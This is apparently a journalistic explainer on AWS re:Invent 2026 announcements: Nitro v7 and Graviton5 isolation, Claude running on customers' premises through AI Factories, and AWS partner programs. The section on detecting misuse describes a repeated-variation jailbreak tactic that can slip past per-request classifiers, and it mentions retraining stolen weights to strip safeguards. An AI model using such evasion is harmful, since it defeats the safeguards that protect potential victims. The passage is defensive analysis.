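C9gn offers up to 600 gigabits per second, six times as much as the largest general-purpose Graviton5 server. At that speed, the 626-gigabyte version of Ergo would take about 8 seconds to copy instead of 50, if the storage were fast enough. In August, AWS (2026) was already advertising the same maximum for C8gn, the Graviton4 version, so C9gn's improvements must come from the newer processor and Nitro v7.

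One of the planned types will have up to 120 terabytes of local storage, according to Dotson, about ten times as much as today's largest general-purpose Graviton5 server. This would suit a data warehouse that agents query constantly, because the data would be on the server itself.

The other will have up to 3 terabytes of fast memory, twice as much as today's high-memory version. Vector search is a good use for it. A vector of 1,024 numbers takes up about 4 kilobytes, so 3 terabytes could hold roughly 730 million vectors, not counting the index that speeds up search.

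### How Nitro works

Most customers rent a *virtual machine*, a share of a physical server that behaves like a complete computer. A program called a *hypervisor* divides the server among customers. In older designs, the hypervisor and its helper programs also handled networking and storage on the main processor. This left less computing power for customers, and an administrator who logged in for maintenance could often reach customers' data.

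AWS introduced Nitro in 2017 to move most of this work elsewhere. Vaughan-Nichols (2026), in *AWS Rolls Out Nitro Sandboxes to Give Containers Their Own VM Security*, quotes a Techstrong TV interview in which Mark Ryland, AWS's director of security, said that "we strip the hypervisor down to the absolute minimum". When an agent saves a test report, for example, the following happens:

1. The agent's program writes the file to what looks like an ordinary disk.
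2. The request goes to a Nitro card, a small separate computer inside the server's case.
3. The card encrypts the data if the customer has turned encryption on, and sends it over the network to AWS's storage system.
4. The main processor carries on with the agent's next test. The small hypervisor that remains there only divides up the cores and memory.

AWS staff can't log in to the server. For maintenance, they send commands from a fixed list, such as one to restart a virtual machine. AWS checks who sent each command and logs it, and none of the commands return customer data.

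### What does version 7 add?

Nitro v7 is mainly faster. Haranas reports that Garman said the card carries up to 1.6 terabits per second, four times as much as v6. It handles 50 percent more packets (the small units in which networks send data) per second and passes ten times as many messages. A program that sends large files could get up to four times the speed, but one limited by the number of small packets would gain at most 50 percent.

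In the new P7 UltraServers, the higher message rate may help more than the bandwidth does, because GPUs that share a large model exchange many small messages.

Nitro also protects data on accelerators, but that isn't new in v7. AWS said in 2024 that its employees had no way to reach data that customers send to a GPU or a Trainium chip (AWSInsider, 2024). Garman named no additional protection for accelerators when he described v7 in his keynote. The 2024 claim still matters, including for Claude and customers' prompts when the model runs on customers' own premises.

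### Keeping agents apart

An agent may run code that nobody has read, so it should be isolated from other agents in case it makes a mistake or downloads something malicious. Companies often run each program in a *container*, which has its own files but shares the server's *kernel*, the core of the operating system, with other containers. A flaw in the kernel could expose every container on the server.

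Nitro Sandboxes give each container a small virtual machine with a separate kernel. Vaughan-Nichols reports that they are available in all of AWS's commercial regions at no charge beyond the server. InfoQ's *AWS Nitro Sandboxes Put Each EKS Pod in its Own MicroVM* (2026) lists the main limits. A sandbox can't use a GPU directly, and each virtual processor can support at most five sandboxes. A server with 192 virtual processors and 768 gigabytes of memory could therefore hold 960 sandboxes, but each would get less than one gigabyte.

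Many x86 cores run two threads at once, and sandboxes on servers with such cores get only half the computing power. Graviton5's cores run one thread each, so it should avoid this loss.

Graviton5 servers also have the Nitro Isolation Engine, a small program beneath the hypervisor. It controls the tables that assign physical memory to each virtual machine. If an error in those tables gave two agents the same memory, one could read the other's passwords.

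AWS used formal proof to rule out such errors, much as Greenlight does for an agent's rules. Mulligan (2025), in *Nitro Isolation Engine*, describes the confidentiality proof as a form of *noninterference*, which in simplified form means

if *s* ~ *t*, then *f*(*s*) ~ *f*(*t*).

Here *s* and *t* are two states of the server that look identical to agent B, and *f* is an operation by the engine. Suppose agent A's password is "red" in *s* and "blue" in *t*. If the two states still look identical to B after every operation, B can't learn the password from these operations. The proof excludes information that A is allowed to send out.

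Mulligan's team also proved that one virtual machine's operations can't change another's private data, and that the code always finishes without crashing. A computer checked the models and proofs, which came to about 260,000 lines. AWS (2026) later gave the figure as 330,000 lines in its slides.

Saidi writes in *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine* that the proof covers the operations that start, run and shut down a virtual machine, and that AWS still has to extend it to other important parts. The proof also assumes that the hardware works correctly, and that the compiler correctly turns the source code into machine code. It probably doesn't cover a processor flaw that leaks data through tiny differences in timing.

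AWS offers the engine on Graviton5 servers, where agents would run their code. The Vera Rubin UltraServers, which run models on GPUs, have Nvidia's own processors, so the proof doesn't cover them.

### Can AWS's own staff get in?

AWS calls its design *zero operator access*. Besides having no operator login, the servers accept only software that carries AWS's digital signature and comes through an authorized deployment service, so an employee who wrote a program to copy customers' memory couldn't simply install it.

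*Attestation* lets customers check some of the software themselves. AWS offers it in Nitro Enclaves, which are closed-off areas within a rented server, and in the confidential mode of Nitro Sandboxes. If a company wants an agent to read encrypted payroll files, attestation could work like this:

1. Nitro calculates a fingerprint of the software in the sandbox. Changing even one character of the software would change the fingerprint.
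2. Nitro signs the fingerprint with a secret key that the agent can't read.
3. The service that holds the payroll key checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with the version the company approved.
4. If they match, the service releases the key. If someone has altered the software, the files stay encrypted.

The main outside review came from NCC Group, a British security consultancy that AWS hired to examine Nitro's design in 2023. Liguori writes in *AWS Nitro System gets independent affirmation of its confidential compute capabilities* that NCC found no gaps in the design that would undermine seven statements by AWS. These include that no employee can log in to a server and that AWS always logs the use of administrative commands.

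This is useful evidence because NCC's reputation depends on finding such gaps. But a design review can't show that every server follows the design. The statements about network traffic and attached storage volumes cover only encrypted data, and none of the seven mentions accelerators. The review also came before Graviton5, the Isolation Engine and Nitro v7. AWS plans to let third parties inspect the engine's source code and proofs, which would make the outside evidence more relevant to what customers now use.

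Customers still have to trust AWS as a company. AWS designs the cards, signs their software and holds the keys behind attestation, so the servers would accept a harmful update if AWS signed it. The design therefore protects much better against a dishonest employee than against a management decision or a secret court order. According to AWS's slides, its service terms also include the limits on staff access, which gives customers a legal claim if AWS breaks them. But customers would have to discover the breach first, and they might have no way to do so from outside AWS.

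## How can Claude run inside a customer's own data center?

Laws or internal rules require some banks and government agencies to keep certain data on their own premises, so they can't send it to AWS's buildings, however well Nitro isolates it there. AWS can instead install AI Factories, which are groups of AI servers it launched at re:Invent 2025, in a customer's own data center. AWS (2025) promised that customers would have these servers running months or years sooner than if they built their own.

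Anthropic keeps Claude's weights private, so a bank can't buy servers and install the model itself, as it could with Ergo. According to Amazon's *AWS and Anthropic bring Claude on-premises via AI Factories* (2026), the new offer is the first that lets customers run Claude in their own data centers. They call the model through Amazon Bedrock, as they would in the cloud.

### Who supplies what

The customer supplies the space, electricity and cooling, in a building it owns or rents. AWS supplies and owns the accelerators, storage and network equipment, and runs everything. AWS states in its FAQ on AI Factories that only its own personnel may operate the equipment. Amazon asks customers only for space and power, although Wheatley (2026) writes in *AWS and Anthropic bring frontier AI to customers' on-premises environments* that customers provide the hardware.

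Installation takes about three to six months once the customer hands over a finished site. Each AI Factory is attached to a *parent Region*, one of the geographic areas where AWS has ordinary data centers. Developers use the same console and commands as in that Region. A customer can keep the AI Factory to itself or share it with a group it trusts, such as the ministries of one country.

AWS sets the price separately for each customer after assessing the site, and doesn't appear to have published a minimum size. SemiAnalysis estimates that a Trainium3 chip costs a very large cloud company $1.05 an hour. At that rate, a full system of 144 chips would cost AWS about $1.3 million a year. The customer's bill could differ a good deal, because AWS adds a margin and the customer pays for the electricity.

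A bank that calls Claude in the cloud usually pays by the token, so it pays nothing when it isn't using the model. Dedicated hardware costs money even when idle, but the bank doesn't have to compete with other customers for the chips, which helps when accelerators are scarce.

### What exactly did the companies announce?

Sources disagree on whether the news came out on December 1 or 2. Amazon published its official announcement at 14:00 UTC on December 2, and Wheatley's article appeared within the same minute, which suggests an agreed release time. But EconoTimes' *AWS and Anthropic Offer On-Site Claude to Enterprise Customers* (2026) had already appeared at 14:58 UTC on December 1. KBY Technologies' *Claude On Premises* gives the date as December 1 because TechCrunch reported that the news came on Tuesday.

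Customers can choose from Claude Opus, Sonnet and Haiku. Fable, the most capable line Anthropic sells openly, is available only in some countries. *Claude on-premises* (Cornelißen, 2026) adds that companies can set up Claude Code and Claude Cowork, Anthropic's tools for programmers and office workers, to use the model on site.

AWS offers OpenAI's models in the same way. According to Business Quarter's *AWS expands on-premises enterprise AI capabilities* (2026), Claude and OpenAI's models run through Bedrock on dedicated hardware in the customer's building, and availability varies by location. Sabah's *Şirketler yapay zekayı kendi sunucularında çalıştırabilecek* (2026) and Boero's *Pour la première fois, Claude d'Anthropic peut tourner dans le data center* (2026) report the same expansion. It is unclear which OpenAI models are included.

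Amazon named three organizations that are "looking to" bring Claude on-premises: Akbank, a Turkish bank; Forlex, a Brazilian legal technology company; and Petrobras, Brazil's state-controlled energy company. Wheatley, however, writes that Akbank "is using" the service for customer support and risk management. Amazon's wording is safer to rely on, because Amazon would have good reason to mention a working installation.

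Petrobras has shown interest in the hardware, saying in a statement on AWS's product page that AI Factories bring cloud technology into its own data centers in a way that meets regulatory requirements. The statement is about AI Factories in general and doesn't show that Claude is running there.

Amazon wrote that customers can "now" run Claude on-premises, but KBY Technologies points out that the announcement gives no formal release stage, price or list of countries. A British hospital, for example, couldn't tell from the announcement whether Claude is available on-premises in the United Kingdom.

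### What happens to one request?

Suppose an employee of a bank asks an application to summarize a customer's complaint about a card payment. With the arrangement that AWS describes in its FAQ, the request could go like this:

1. The application sends the complaint to Bedrock's *endpoint*, the network address where the service accepts requests. AWS installs a private network connection at the site, so the text doesn't have to cross the public internet.
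2. AWS's permission system checks whether the application may use Claude. The bank decides who gets permission.
3. Accelerators in the bank's data center run Claude on the complaint and write the summary.
4. The summary returns over the private connection, and the application shows it to the employee.

The *data plane* is AWS's term for the part of a service that handles customers' content. The *control plane* is the part that manages the service, for example by adding a server or changing a permission. In an AI Factory, the data plane stays on site by default, but the control plane is tied to the parent Region. The table shows what this means for the bank.

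| What | Does it cross the boundary? |
|---|---|
| Prompts, replies and uploaded files | No, if the application uses the endpoint on site |
| Claude's weights | They have to come in from outside; AWS doesn't appear to have described how |
| New models and software updates | They come in from outside |
| Management commands | They pass through the parent Region |
| Billing records | Presumably they go out, but their contents are unclear |
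| Logs and performance measurements | Unclear |
| Data that the application stores in a service in the Region | Yes |

AWS writes that Bedrock endpoints "can" operate inside the AI Factory, but customers can also reach the AI Factory through the parent Region's endpoints. The bank's engineers should therefore check which endpoint their application uses.

Data can more easily leave by accident through other AWS services. According to the FAQ, Aurora, DynamoDB (another database) and ordinary S3 storage are in the Region. If the application saves its summary in Aurora there, the details of the complaint leave the building even though Claude runs on site. An agent that uses Claude on site but searches for business records in the Region also sends data out.

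Billing records could be harmless. A list showing that an account used 3,000 tokens at 10:14 doesn't contain the complaint, although it shows when the bank is busy. Logs are riskier because developers sometimes put whole requests in them to help find errors. KBY Technologies advises customers to ask AWS which logs and measurements leave the site and where they go.

AWS doesn't appear to offer a fully disconnected version. AWS has described AI Factories as "physically isolated", which evidently means that other customers don't share the hardware. Cornelißen found no description from AWS or Anthropic of operation without a network. It is also unclear how long Claude would keep answering if it lost the connection to the AWS Region, which would matter to a military customer.

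### Whose secrets are in the building?

The bank wants to hide its prompts from AWS and Anthropic, while Anthropic wants to hide Claude's weights from the bank and from anyone who might break in. Someone who copied the weights could run Claude without paying and could retrain it to remove its safeguards, as people did with Ergo within a day of its release.

Anthropic already had to protect Claude's weights from hackers and dishonest employees when Claude ran only in the cloud. On a customer's premises, the customer controls who can physically reach the servers, and might want to copy the weights itself.

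If Nitro keeps AWS's staff out of the servers, they can't see either the prompts or the weights. The bank's applications reach Claude only through Bedrock, which returns text, not weights. If AWS encrypts the stored weights, a thief who took a disk should be unable to read them.

Amazon says AWS "meets the security requirements set by Anthropic", but neither company appears to have published those requirements. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the requirements cover encryption, staff background checks, cameras or the locks on the server cabinets.

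Amazon also says Nitro v7 is one reason Anthropic agreed, according to *AWS вперше робить Anthropic Claude доступним локально* (Сизов, 2026). It isn't clear what v7 changed, because AWS was already promising this protection for accelerators in 2024, and the FAQ lists several types of server that AWS introduced before v7. A customer should ask which version of Nitro its servers will have.

Physical access is the hardest part of the problem. Someone alone with a server for long enough might attach equipment to its circuits and read data as it moves between parts. Encryption makes this much harder, but a model has to be unencrypted somewhere while a chip is using it. AWS doesn't appear to have said how an AI Factory would detect such an attack.

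Limiting outgoing traffic would make it harder to steal Claude over the network. Anthropic doesn't publish Claude's size, but if it were as large as the smallest official version of Ergo, 626 gigabytes, copying it would take about 83 minutes at 1 gigabit per second and almost six days at 10 megabits per second. A bank could still get its answers at the lower speed, since 1,000 tokens of text are only about 4 kilobytes. AWS doesn't appear to have said whether it uses such a limit.

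Protecting the weights also doesn't stop a customer from imitating the model. A company could save millions of Claude's answers and train its own model on them, a technique called *distillation*. A provider that can see requests may notice a customer collecting answers on that scale, but Anthropic can't see the requests in an AI Factory.

The customer's data is better protected than under most cloud contracts. Cornelißen quotes The Register's remark that an ordinary commitment not to store data is "a promise rather than a technical barrier". Here there is a technical barrier, but AWS designed it and the description of it comes from AWS. Albertson reported that Garman told the keynote audience "not even Amazon employees can access your data". Cornelißen found no independent check of that claim, and NCC Group's findings on Nitro didn't mention accelerators.

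### How does anyone detect misuse?

An employee of the bank could ask Claude to help break into another company's network, or a criminal could do so with the employee's stolen password. Anthropic defends against this in two ways, only one of which is easy to combine with secret prompts.

A *real-time classifier* is a program that checks each request or answer as it passes and can block it. It could run beside Claude in the AI Factory without anyone seeing the text. Anthropic says its classifiers apply even to customers whose prompts it doesn't store.

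The other defense looks for patterns across many requests. In Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, one example is an attack that sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden request in the hope that one will work. If each variation has a 1 percent chance of success and the attempts are independent, 300 of them give the attacker a chance of

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95 percent.

A classifier that judges each request separately may miss the one that succeeds. Someone who sees the 299 failed attempts before it would easily recognize an attack, but only if a system has saved them.

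Anthropic requires data to be stored for 30 days for its most capable models. Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists every Fable and Mythos model since June 2026. The rule applies on every platform where customers can use them, including Bedrock. Opus, Sonnet and Haiku aren't on the list. Running them on site probably changes little about how Anthropic detects misuse, because Anthropic already couldn't access prompts sent to them on Bedrock.

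Fable is the difficult case because of its data retention requirements. In June, InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) reported that to use the model, customers had to let AWS send their prompts and outputs to Anthropic, where people could review them. Anthropic now says that data retained for Bedrock customers stays in AWS. According to AWS documentation, Bedrock blocks a request if the model requires data storage and the customer's account forbids it.

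Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a newer system that seems closer to what an AI Factory needs. The customer keeps the stored prompts in its own cloud account, encrypted with its own keys. Anthropic's automated systems search the prompts for signs of misuse and send any warnings to the customer, without review by Anthropic's staff. OpenAI introduced a similar policy a month earlier, according to The Stack.

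The new system began rolling out in phases in the autumn. Until it is ready, some customers can use Fable for their own internal applications without any storage.

Neither company appears to have explained how these rules work in an AI Factory. Anthropic says AWS customers can keep their stored prompts in Amazon S3, but ordinary S3 is in the Region, and AI Factories have a different version, S3 Express One Zone. If the safeguards work only with ordinary S3, a bank would have to send its prompts out of its data center for Anthropic's software to check them. If the safeguards work on site, Anthropic's detection software would have to run there too, or access the prompts from outside.

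AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* describes the company's own automated checks for violations and says AWS may store or review prompts and outputs in limited circumstances. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that nobody at AWS can see them, unless AWS makes an exception for AI Factories. A customer should have its contract specify whether that exception exists.

A warning system helps only if the people who receive the warnings want to act on them. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that the customer's security team would have to work through the alerts. A bank would want to know about a stolen password. But if a government agency used Claude for something that Anthropic forbids, the alerts would go to that same agency. Anthropic's usage policy would still apply, but Anthropic might never learn that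 anyone had broken it.

Lauren Polansky, who works on products at Anthropic, told Albertson that protecting customers' data and keeping AI safe "used to be in conflict" but no longer are. Her claim is too optimistic for Fable in an AI Factory. The new safeguards reduce the conflict when customers are honest and want help catching intruders, but they do much less when the customer is misusing the model.

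### Is this "sovereign" AI?

AWS calls AI Factories "sovereign by design", meaning that customers control where their data is, who can access it, and how AWS secures and runs their workloads. Governments often mean more by sovereignty, including which country's laws apply and whether a foreign company can switch the service off.

AWS has a strong case on data location. The prompts can stay in the bank's own building. The bank can also keep its encryption keys outside AWS, and AWS can agree to rules on the nationality or security clearance of local staff. This could satisfy a regulator whose only demand is that data stay in the country.

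The law is less certain because AWS and Anthropic are American companies. The US CLOUD Act of 2018 lets American authorities demand data that such a company controls, even when it is stored abroad. If AWS can't read the prompts, it may have nothing useful to hand over. But AWS writes and signs the software on the servers, so a court might ask whether it could change that software to get the data. Cornelißen notes that neither company addressed the CLOUD Act in its announcement.

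Control over the service is the weakest point. AWS and Anthropic decide which models a country gets and when old versions are withdrawn. If the United States banned exports of Claude to Türkiye, Akbank could be left with servers but no model it was allowed to run on them. Cornelißen says AWS and Anthropic keep control of the system even when it is in the customer's own building.

The table compares Claude in an AI Factory with the two most obvious alternatives.

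| | Claude in the cloud | Claude in an AI Factory | Ergo on the customer's own servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the model runs | AWS's data center | Customer's data center | Customer's data center |
| Who operates the servers | AWS | AWS | Customer |
| Who can withdraw the model | AWS or Anthropic | AWS or Anthropic | Nobody can remove a downloaded copy |
| Who has to keep the servers secure | Mainly AWS | AWS, with the customer guarding the building | Customer |

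An AI Factory therefore gives a customer control over its data, but not independence. The word "sovereign" fairly describes that control but is misleading if it implies independence.

### Open models and other suppliers

A customer that needs independence is better off with an open-weight model on hardware it owns. It can disconnect the servers completely and keep using the same model for ten years. But it also has to find engineers to run the servers, and pay someone to work nights if it wants security flaws fixed overnight.

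The customer may also get worse answers. Claude Opus 5.5 clearly beat Ergo on Amazon's private coding tasks, although open models did better than Opus on some public tests. A bank that mostly wants summaries of complaints may not notice a difference, so it should try an open model on a few hundred real complaints before paying for an AI Factory.

Sizov sees this competition as a reason for Anthropic to join. More companies are running open models on their own hardware, and Anthropic can't compete for that work with a closed model that exists only in the cloud. An AI Factory lets Anthropic sell to these companies without publishing its model's weights.

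AWS also has rivals in on-site equipment. When it launched AI Factories, analyst Steven Dickens said in TechTarget's *AWS AI Factories target hybrid cloud AI infrastructure* that Dell, Lenovo and HPE had already been focusing on such systems for two years. Another analyst wondered whether AWS had enough people to install and repair hardware in customers' buildings. AWS has long experience running its own data centers, but that work differs from sending technicians to customers' sites, such as an oil company's in Brazil.

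KBY Technologies expects Microsoft and Google to respond with their own offers. Google, however, began offering its closed Gemini models on customers' premises in 2025, including on systems with no outside connection. So AWS isn't the first to put a leading closed model in a customer's building, although the option is new for Anthropic's customers.

### What are Claude Managed Agents?

Amazon also announced Claude Managed Agents for Amazon Bedrock alongside on-premises Claude. This service is in preview and runs in AWS's cloud, not in the customer's data center.

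The service provides Anthropic's *harness*, the software that turns a model into an agent. If an insurance company asks an agent to check 200 claims, the harness passes Claude's requests to the right tools, returns the results and keeps track of which claims are done. A company would otherwise have to write and maintain this software itself.

According to KBY Technologies, Bedrock runs the agent and stores its memory and session history, while the agent's tools and code stay in the customer's own AWS account. But their results have to reach Claude, so the text of each claim still goes to Bedrock. AWS says it doesn't share customers' data with Anthropic.

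That is the main change from an earlier way of using the same agents. Anthropic's *Introducing the Claude Platform on AWS* had already announced Managed Agents for AWS customers, who could pay through their AWS bill. Anthropic handles any retained data on that platform, while AWS processes it on Bedrock. An insurer that has approved AWS as a supplier but not Anthropic may find it much easier to get legal approval for the new version.

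Anthropic has also been testing a version that customers host themselves, which EconoTimes describes as a private beta. Cornelißen writes that since November companies have been able to run the agents in their own network with a model of their choice.

Amazon doesn't appear to have said whether the Bedrock version will come to AI Factories. For now, a bank whose data can't leave the building would have to run its own agent software next to the Claude model on site.

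## What did AWS offer the firms that build and sell agents for others?

A bank that needs its own agent software will often hire another company to write it. AWS has more than 140,000 *partners*, Millward reports, and many of them do this work. Some are consultancies, which design and build systems for a customer. Others sell finished software, often through AWS Marketplace, where agents can now buy some of it. Managed-service firms run a customer's systems from day to day. With agents, that job also includes controlling inference costs and checking the quality of the answers.

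AWS needs these firms because a company rarely gains much by adding an agent without changing how it works. Julia White, AWS's marketing chief, told reporters that customers had tried this over the past year without "exponential results". An insurer that wants an agent to settle claims must decide which payments the agent may approve and what its claims staff will do instead. Few insurers have people who can both answer such questions and build the agent, and AWS can't send its own engineers to all of them. Borno said in Haranas (2026), *AWS' $1B FDE Push*, that demand for such help exceeds supply. AWS benefits if customers believe that, but the shortage may well be real. Intuitive.AI, one of the partners, says it placed about 42 engineers on large projects in one month.

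### How does AWS pay its partners?

On top of what customers pay them, AWS offers partners funding for marketing, a first workshop with a customer, a trial, and moving a system into production. Later, it rewards partners that resell AWS, manage a customer's systems or help the customer reach an agreed business goal. AWS promises the same terms for the same activity everywhere, so partners can work out what they will get before applying.

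AWS spends this money to win later sales. If it puts $50,000 toward a project and the customer then spends $10,000 a month on servers and inference, AWS's revenue from the customer equals its contribution after five months, although recovering the money as profit takes longer.

A new tool, Revenue Measurement, tracks how much AWS revenue each partner brings in. Julia Chen explained in Haranas (2026), *AWS' 10 Big Partner Launches At re:Invent 2026*, that it tags the revenue instead of estimating it, and in 2027 AWS will start using the results to pay incentives, one program at a time. This could discourage partners from making customers' systems cheaper to run, because doing so may reduce the revenue that counts in their favor. AWS funds such cost-saving work separately, which may offset the problem.

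### What is forward deployed engineering?

A *forward deployed engineer* (FDE) joins a customer's department, such as an insurer's claims department, works with its real data and writes the software that the staff will use. A traditional consultant might instead study the department for two months and then recommend an agent. The data company Palantir popularized the use of FDEs, according to The Stack.

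In June 2026, AWS set up its own organization to build AI agents for customers and committed $1 billion to it. CIO Dive reports that teams of five or six engineers work inside the customer's company and leave behind agents that keep running. Constellation Research's *AWS launches forward deployed engineering unit with $1 billion investment* (2026) adds that AWS charges a fixed price for an outcome, not an hourly rate. Part of the $1 billion is for projects that partners lead, but AWS doesn't appear to have said how much.

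A consultancy that copies this pricing could lose money if the work takes too long. Suppose it charges $300,000 for an agent, and its five engineers cost it $1,200 each per working day. If they finish in 45 days, or about 32 working days, they cost $192,000 and the firm keeps $108,000. If they need 90 days, they cost $384,000 and the firm loses $84,000.

### Who can earn the new competency?

A *competency* is AWS's certificate that a partner is good at a particular kind of work. At the conference, AWS launched one for forward deployed engineering. According to Haranas (2026), in *AWS Unleashes New FDE Competency To Get Agentic AI Into Production*, only service firms in the Advanced and Premier tiers of AWS's partner program can apply, and they must already hold the AI and Data Competencies. They must also have a dedicated team of engineers with AWS credentials and show past work for AWS customers.

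AWS introduced those credentials in October. Engineers earn them by completing practical tasks in a test environment, not just by taking a course. Of the three pathways, "Ground" covers company data and its meaning, "Orchestrate" covers building agents that work reliably and recover from failures, and "Prove" covers testing, security and human control.

The partner must also have built a reusable harness. AWS uses the word more broadly here than for Claude Managed Agents, to include tests, connections to tools, and definitions of an industry's business terms. A consultancy that has built a harness for one insurer can start the next insurer's project with much of the work done, which could determine whether the job takes 45 days or 90. The partner keeps the harness permanently, so an insurer should specify in the contract what the consultancy may reuse. Otherwise, tests that the insurer's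 claims experts helped write could help a competitor.

In return, AWS vouches for the partner. World Wide Technology (WWT), a $20 billion technology firm, plans to apply. Joshua Bushman of WWT expects the competency to bring funding and customers that AWS has found. AWS doesn't appear to have published the funding amounts. For the AI Competency, AWS gives partners $50,000 in marketing funds, plus $25,000 in 2026 if they qualify in one of the categories for agents.

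### Are 45 days realistic?

AWS executives describe the goal differently. Borno's slogan, "Live in 45", means that customers should get value within 45 days, while Chen expects projects to reach production in 45 to 90 days. A successful trial might count as value even if an insurer couldn't yet use the agent to settle its daily claims.

The target also excludes the time before the engineers arrive. Bushman thinks it is possible because the customer has by then chosen a model and decided where to run it. Those decisions can take months. The consultancy Thoughtworks says that approval for AWS funding normally takes two to four weeks. If the work can't begin until the funding is approved, even a customer that has decided everything will wait between 59 and 118 days.

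AWS doesn't appear to have published how many projects met the target. It says partners who completed a related training module cut their delivery times by 50 to 80 percent, but it bases this on success stories it selected. Most other coverage relies on CRN's interviews with Chen and Borno and on comments from partners that hope to get business from AWS. An account from a customer whose project ran late would be more informative than another such interview.

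### The other programs

The table shows the terms for each launch. AWS's requirements for the two funding programs are only partly public.

| Launch | Who qualifies | What a partner receives | What it must show or do |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDE Competency | Service firms in the Advanced or Premier tier with AI and Data Competencies | AWS's endorsement; funding and customer referrals, by WWT's account | Credentialed engineers, past projects, a reusable harness |
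| Amplify | Apparently any AWS customer | A ready-made base for web and mobile apps | No partner status, apparently |
| Demand Center and marketing funds | Partners in Partner Central; AWS has opened the funds to more of them | Campaign tools and money for marketing | A funding request |
| Migration Acceleration Program with AWS Transform | Partners that AWS considers eligible | Funding for migrations and new AI systems | A project that AWS approves |
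| Security Health Improvement Program | Service firms with access to AWS's system for sharing sales opportunities | The right to deliver AWS's free security check | Two onboarding calls, 90 minutes in total, and a suitable security tool |

Amplify saves developers from connecting separate cloud services. One command sets up hosting, a PostgreSQL database, user login and an API for the data. AWS says an app can go live in under a minute, and developers can test changes privately and undo them. Amplify is available in nine regions. For the insurer's agent, it would probably save a few days at most, because setting up a website is a small part of the job compared with sorting out the data and approval rules.

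Partner Central is the website where partners manage their business with AWS. It now includes Demand Center, which lets them plan marketing campaigns, ask AWS for money and see how the campaigns perform. Chen said Demand Center can also produce a case study in less than ten minutes, which sometimes used to require an agency.

Another new tool in Partner Central, Account Mapping and Planning, compares a partner's list of possible customers with AWS's records to estimate how likely each company is to buy and identify which AWS programs it could use. Caylent, whose marketing chief praised the tool's speed, got a likelihood score for 72 percent of its leads and program eligibility for 26 percent, according to Haranas. These percentages measure how often the tool returned a result, not whether the companies with high scores went on to buy.

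The Migration Acceleration Program (MAP) helps pay for moving a company's systems to AWS. In 2024, AWS extended a simpler application process to migrations worth up to $10 million a year to AWS, according to its post *Announcing streamlined Migration Acceleration Program (MAP) funding and approval process*. Earlier in 2026, AWS opened the program to new AI systems, CRN's *AWS Exec* reported, so a consultancy can now get funding to build an agent even if the customer isn't moving any systems to AWS.

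AWS Transform uses agents to list a company's existing systems, plan their move and carry it out. At the conference, AWS connected it to MAP, aiming to handle everything from the first sales opportunity to the final payment in one workflow. Cloudamize, which sells migration planning software, says AWS pays MAP partners extra for using Transform.

Chen told CRN that partners' migrations had grown nearly 400 percent since AWS relaunched MAP in 2020, while the number of partners using it had grown 167 percent. That is almost five times as many migrations by 2.67 times as many partners, or nearly twice as many per partner. Cloud computing also grew a great deal in those years, so the increase can't all be due to MAP.

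The Security Health Improvement Program gives any AWS customer a free security check that takes about two hours, covers eleven areas and ends with a prioritized list of improvements. Part of it is for companies that want to run agents. Haranas lists the program among the launches, but AWS had already described it on its security blog. The check can lead to paid work for the partners that deliver it. CirrusHQ, for example, also sells a larger assessment that follows the same method.

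### One project, from first contact to payment

Suppose a consultancy with the FDE Competency wants to sell agents to insurers. A project could go like this:

1. The consultancy uploads a list of 500 insurers to Account Mapping. One of them looks likely to buy, so the consultancy invites it to an event that it planned in Demand Center and paid for partly with marketing funds.
2. The insurer accepts a free security check, which finds an old login with access to every claim. AWS then helps to fund a workshop, where the claims staff choose a first task for an agent: broken windshields, for claims under $500.
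3. AWS contributes to a trial on 300 old claims. The insurer compares the agent's decisions with those its staff made at the time.
4. The insurer agrees to pay $300,000 for a working agent. The consultancy applies for MAP funding to build it and to move the claims database to AWS, and uses Transform to plan the move.
5. Once AWS approves, five engineers join the claims department. They adapt the consultancy's harness, move the database, build the staff's screens with Amplify and set limits on what the agent can pay out.
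6. The agent starts settling real claims. The insurer pays its bill, and AWS pays the consultancy the approved funding in cash or credits.
7. The consultancy keeps the agent running for a monthly fee and may receive a managed-services benefit from AWS as well. Revenue Measurement records how much the insurer spends on AWS.

AWS's funding page doesn't list amounts for these stages. Thoughtworks says it helped a European online retailer secure more than $2 million from AWS and partner programs for a large migration, but that was one of its success stories, so a typical project probably gets less.

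The last step may also be smaller than a consultancy would like. Amazon says it designs forward deployed projects so that customers can manage without help afterwards, and it expects the same of partners under the FDE Competency. This is good for the insurer, but it leaves less work for firms that earn their money running other companies' systems.

### Do AWS and the AI laboratories compete with partners?

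The insurer could also hire engineers from the company that makes the model. According to Channel Dive, OpenAI has moved this work into a separately funded company, and Anthropic has built a services business with Wall Street investors. Business Tech Navigator's *AWS Commits $1 Billion to Forward Deployed Engineering* puts OpenAI's venture at $4 billion and Anthropic's at $1.5 billion. If the insurer chose one of them, the consultancy would lose the $300,000 contract and probably the monthly fee. A laboratory's engineers should know its models best, but a consultancy can more easily recommend a rival's model, or a cheap open one, when that would be good enough.

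AWS and OpenAI now also have a joint offer in which engineers from both companies work inside the customer's systems, according to 최 (2026) in *AWS·오픈AI, 보안 AI 협력 강화⋯취약점 대응에 최대 2500만달러 지원*. The customer keeps control of its data, and the finished application stays in the customer's AWS account after the engineers leave. The companies don't appear to have announced a price or a role for partners.

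OpenAI is also giving away up to $25 million in AWS credits that can only be spent on using its security models on Bedrock. Each eligible customer in an essential industry can get $50,000, so the credits could cover up to 500 customers. They expire on March 31, 2027, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI and AWS Expand Partnership With Cyber Models on Bedrock* (2026), so partners have a few months to sell these customers help with using them.

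Partners who speak publicly say they welcome AWS's own engineers. Sepehr Noorizadeh, the president of BizCloud Experts, called them a "force multiplier" in Haranas (2026), *AWS' Forward Deployed Engineers Is A 'Force Multiplier For Partners'*. He would have little to gain from criticizing AWS in the trade press, but he is probably right for now, because AWS and its partners have more work than they can do.

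That could change if engineers became easier to find, and AWS would then know a lot about its partners' plans. Chen said nobody at AWS sees a company on a partner's list if AWS has no record of it, which suggests AWS may see the companies it does recognize. AWS doesn't appear to have said whether its own engineering unit can use that information.

Small consultancies have the most reason to worry. A ten-person firm below the Advanced tier can't qualify for the competency and receive customers from AWS, as WWT can, even if it has already built several good agents.

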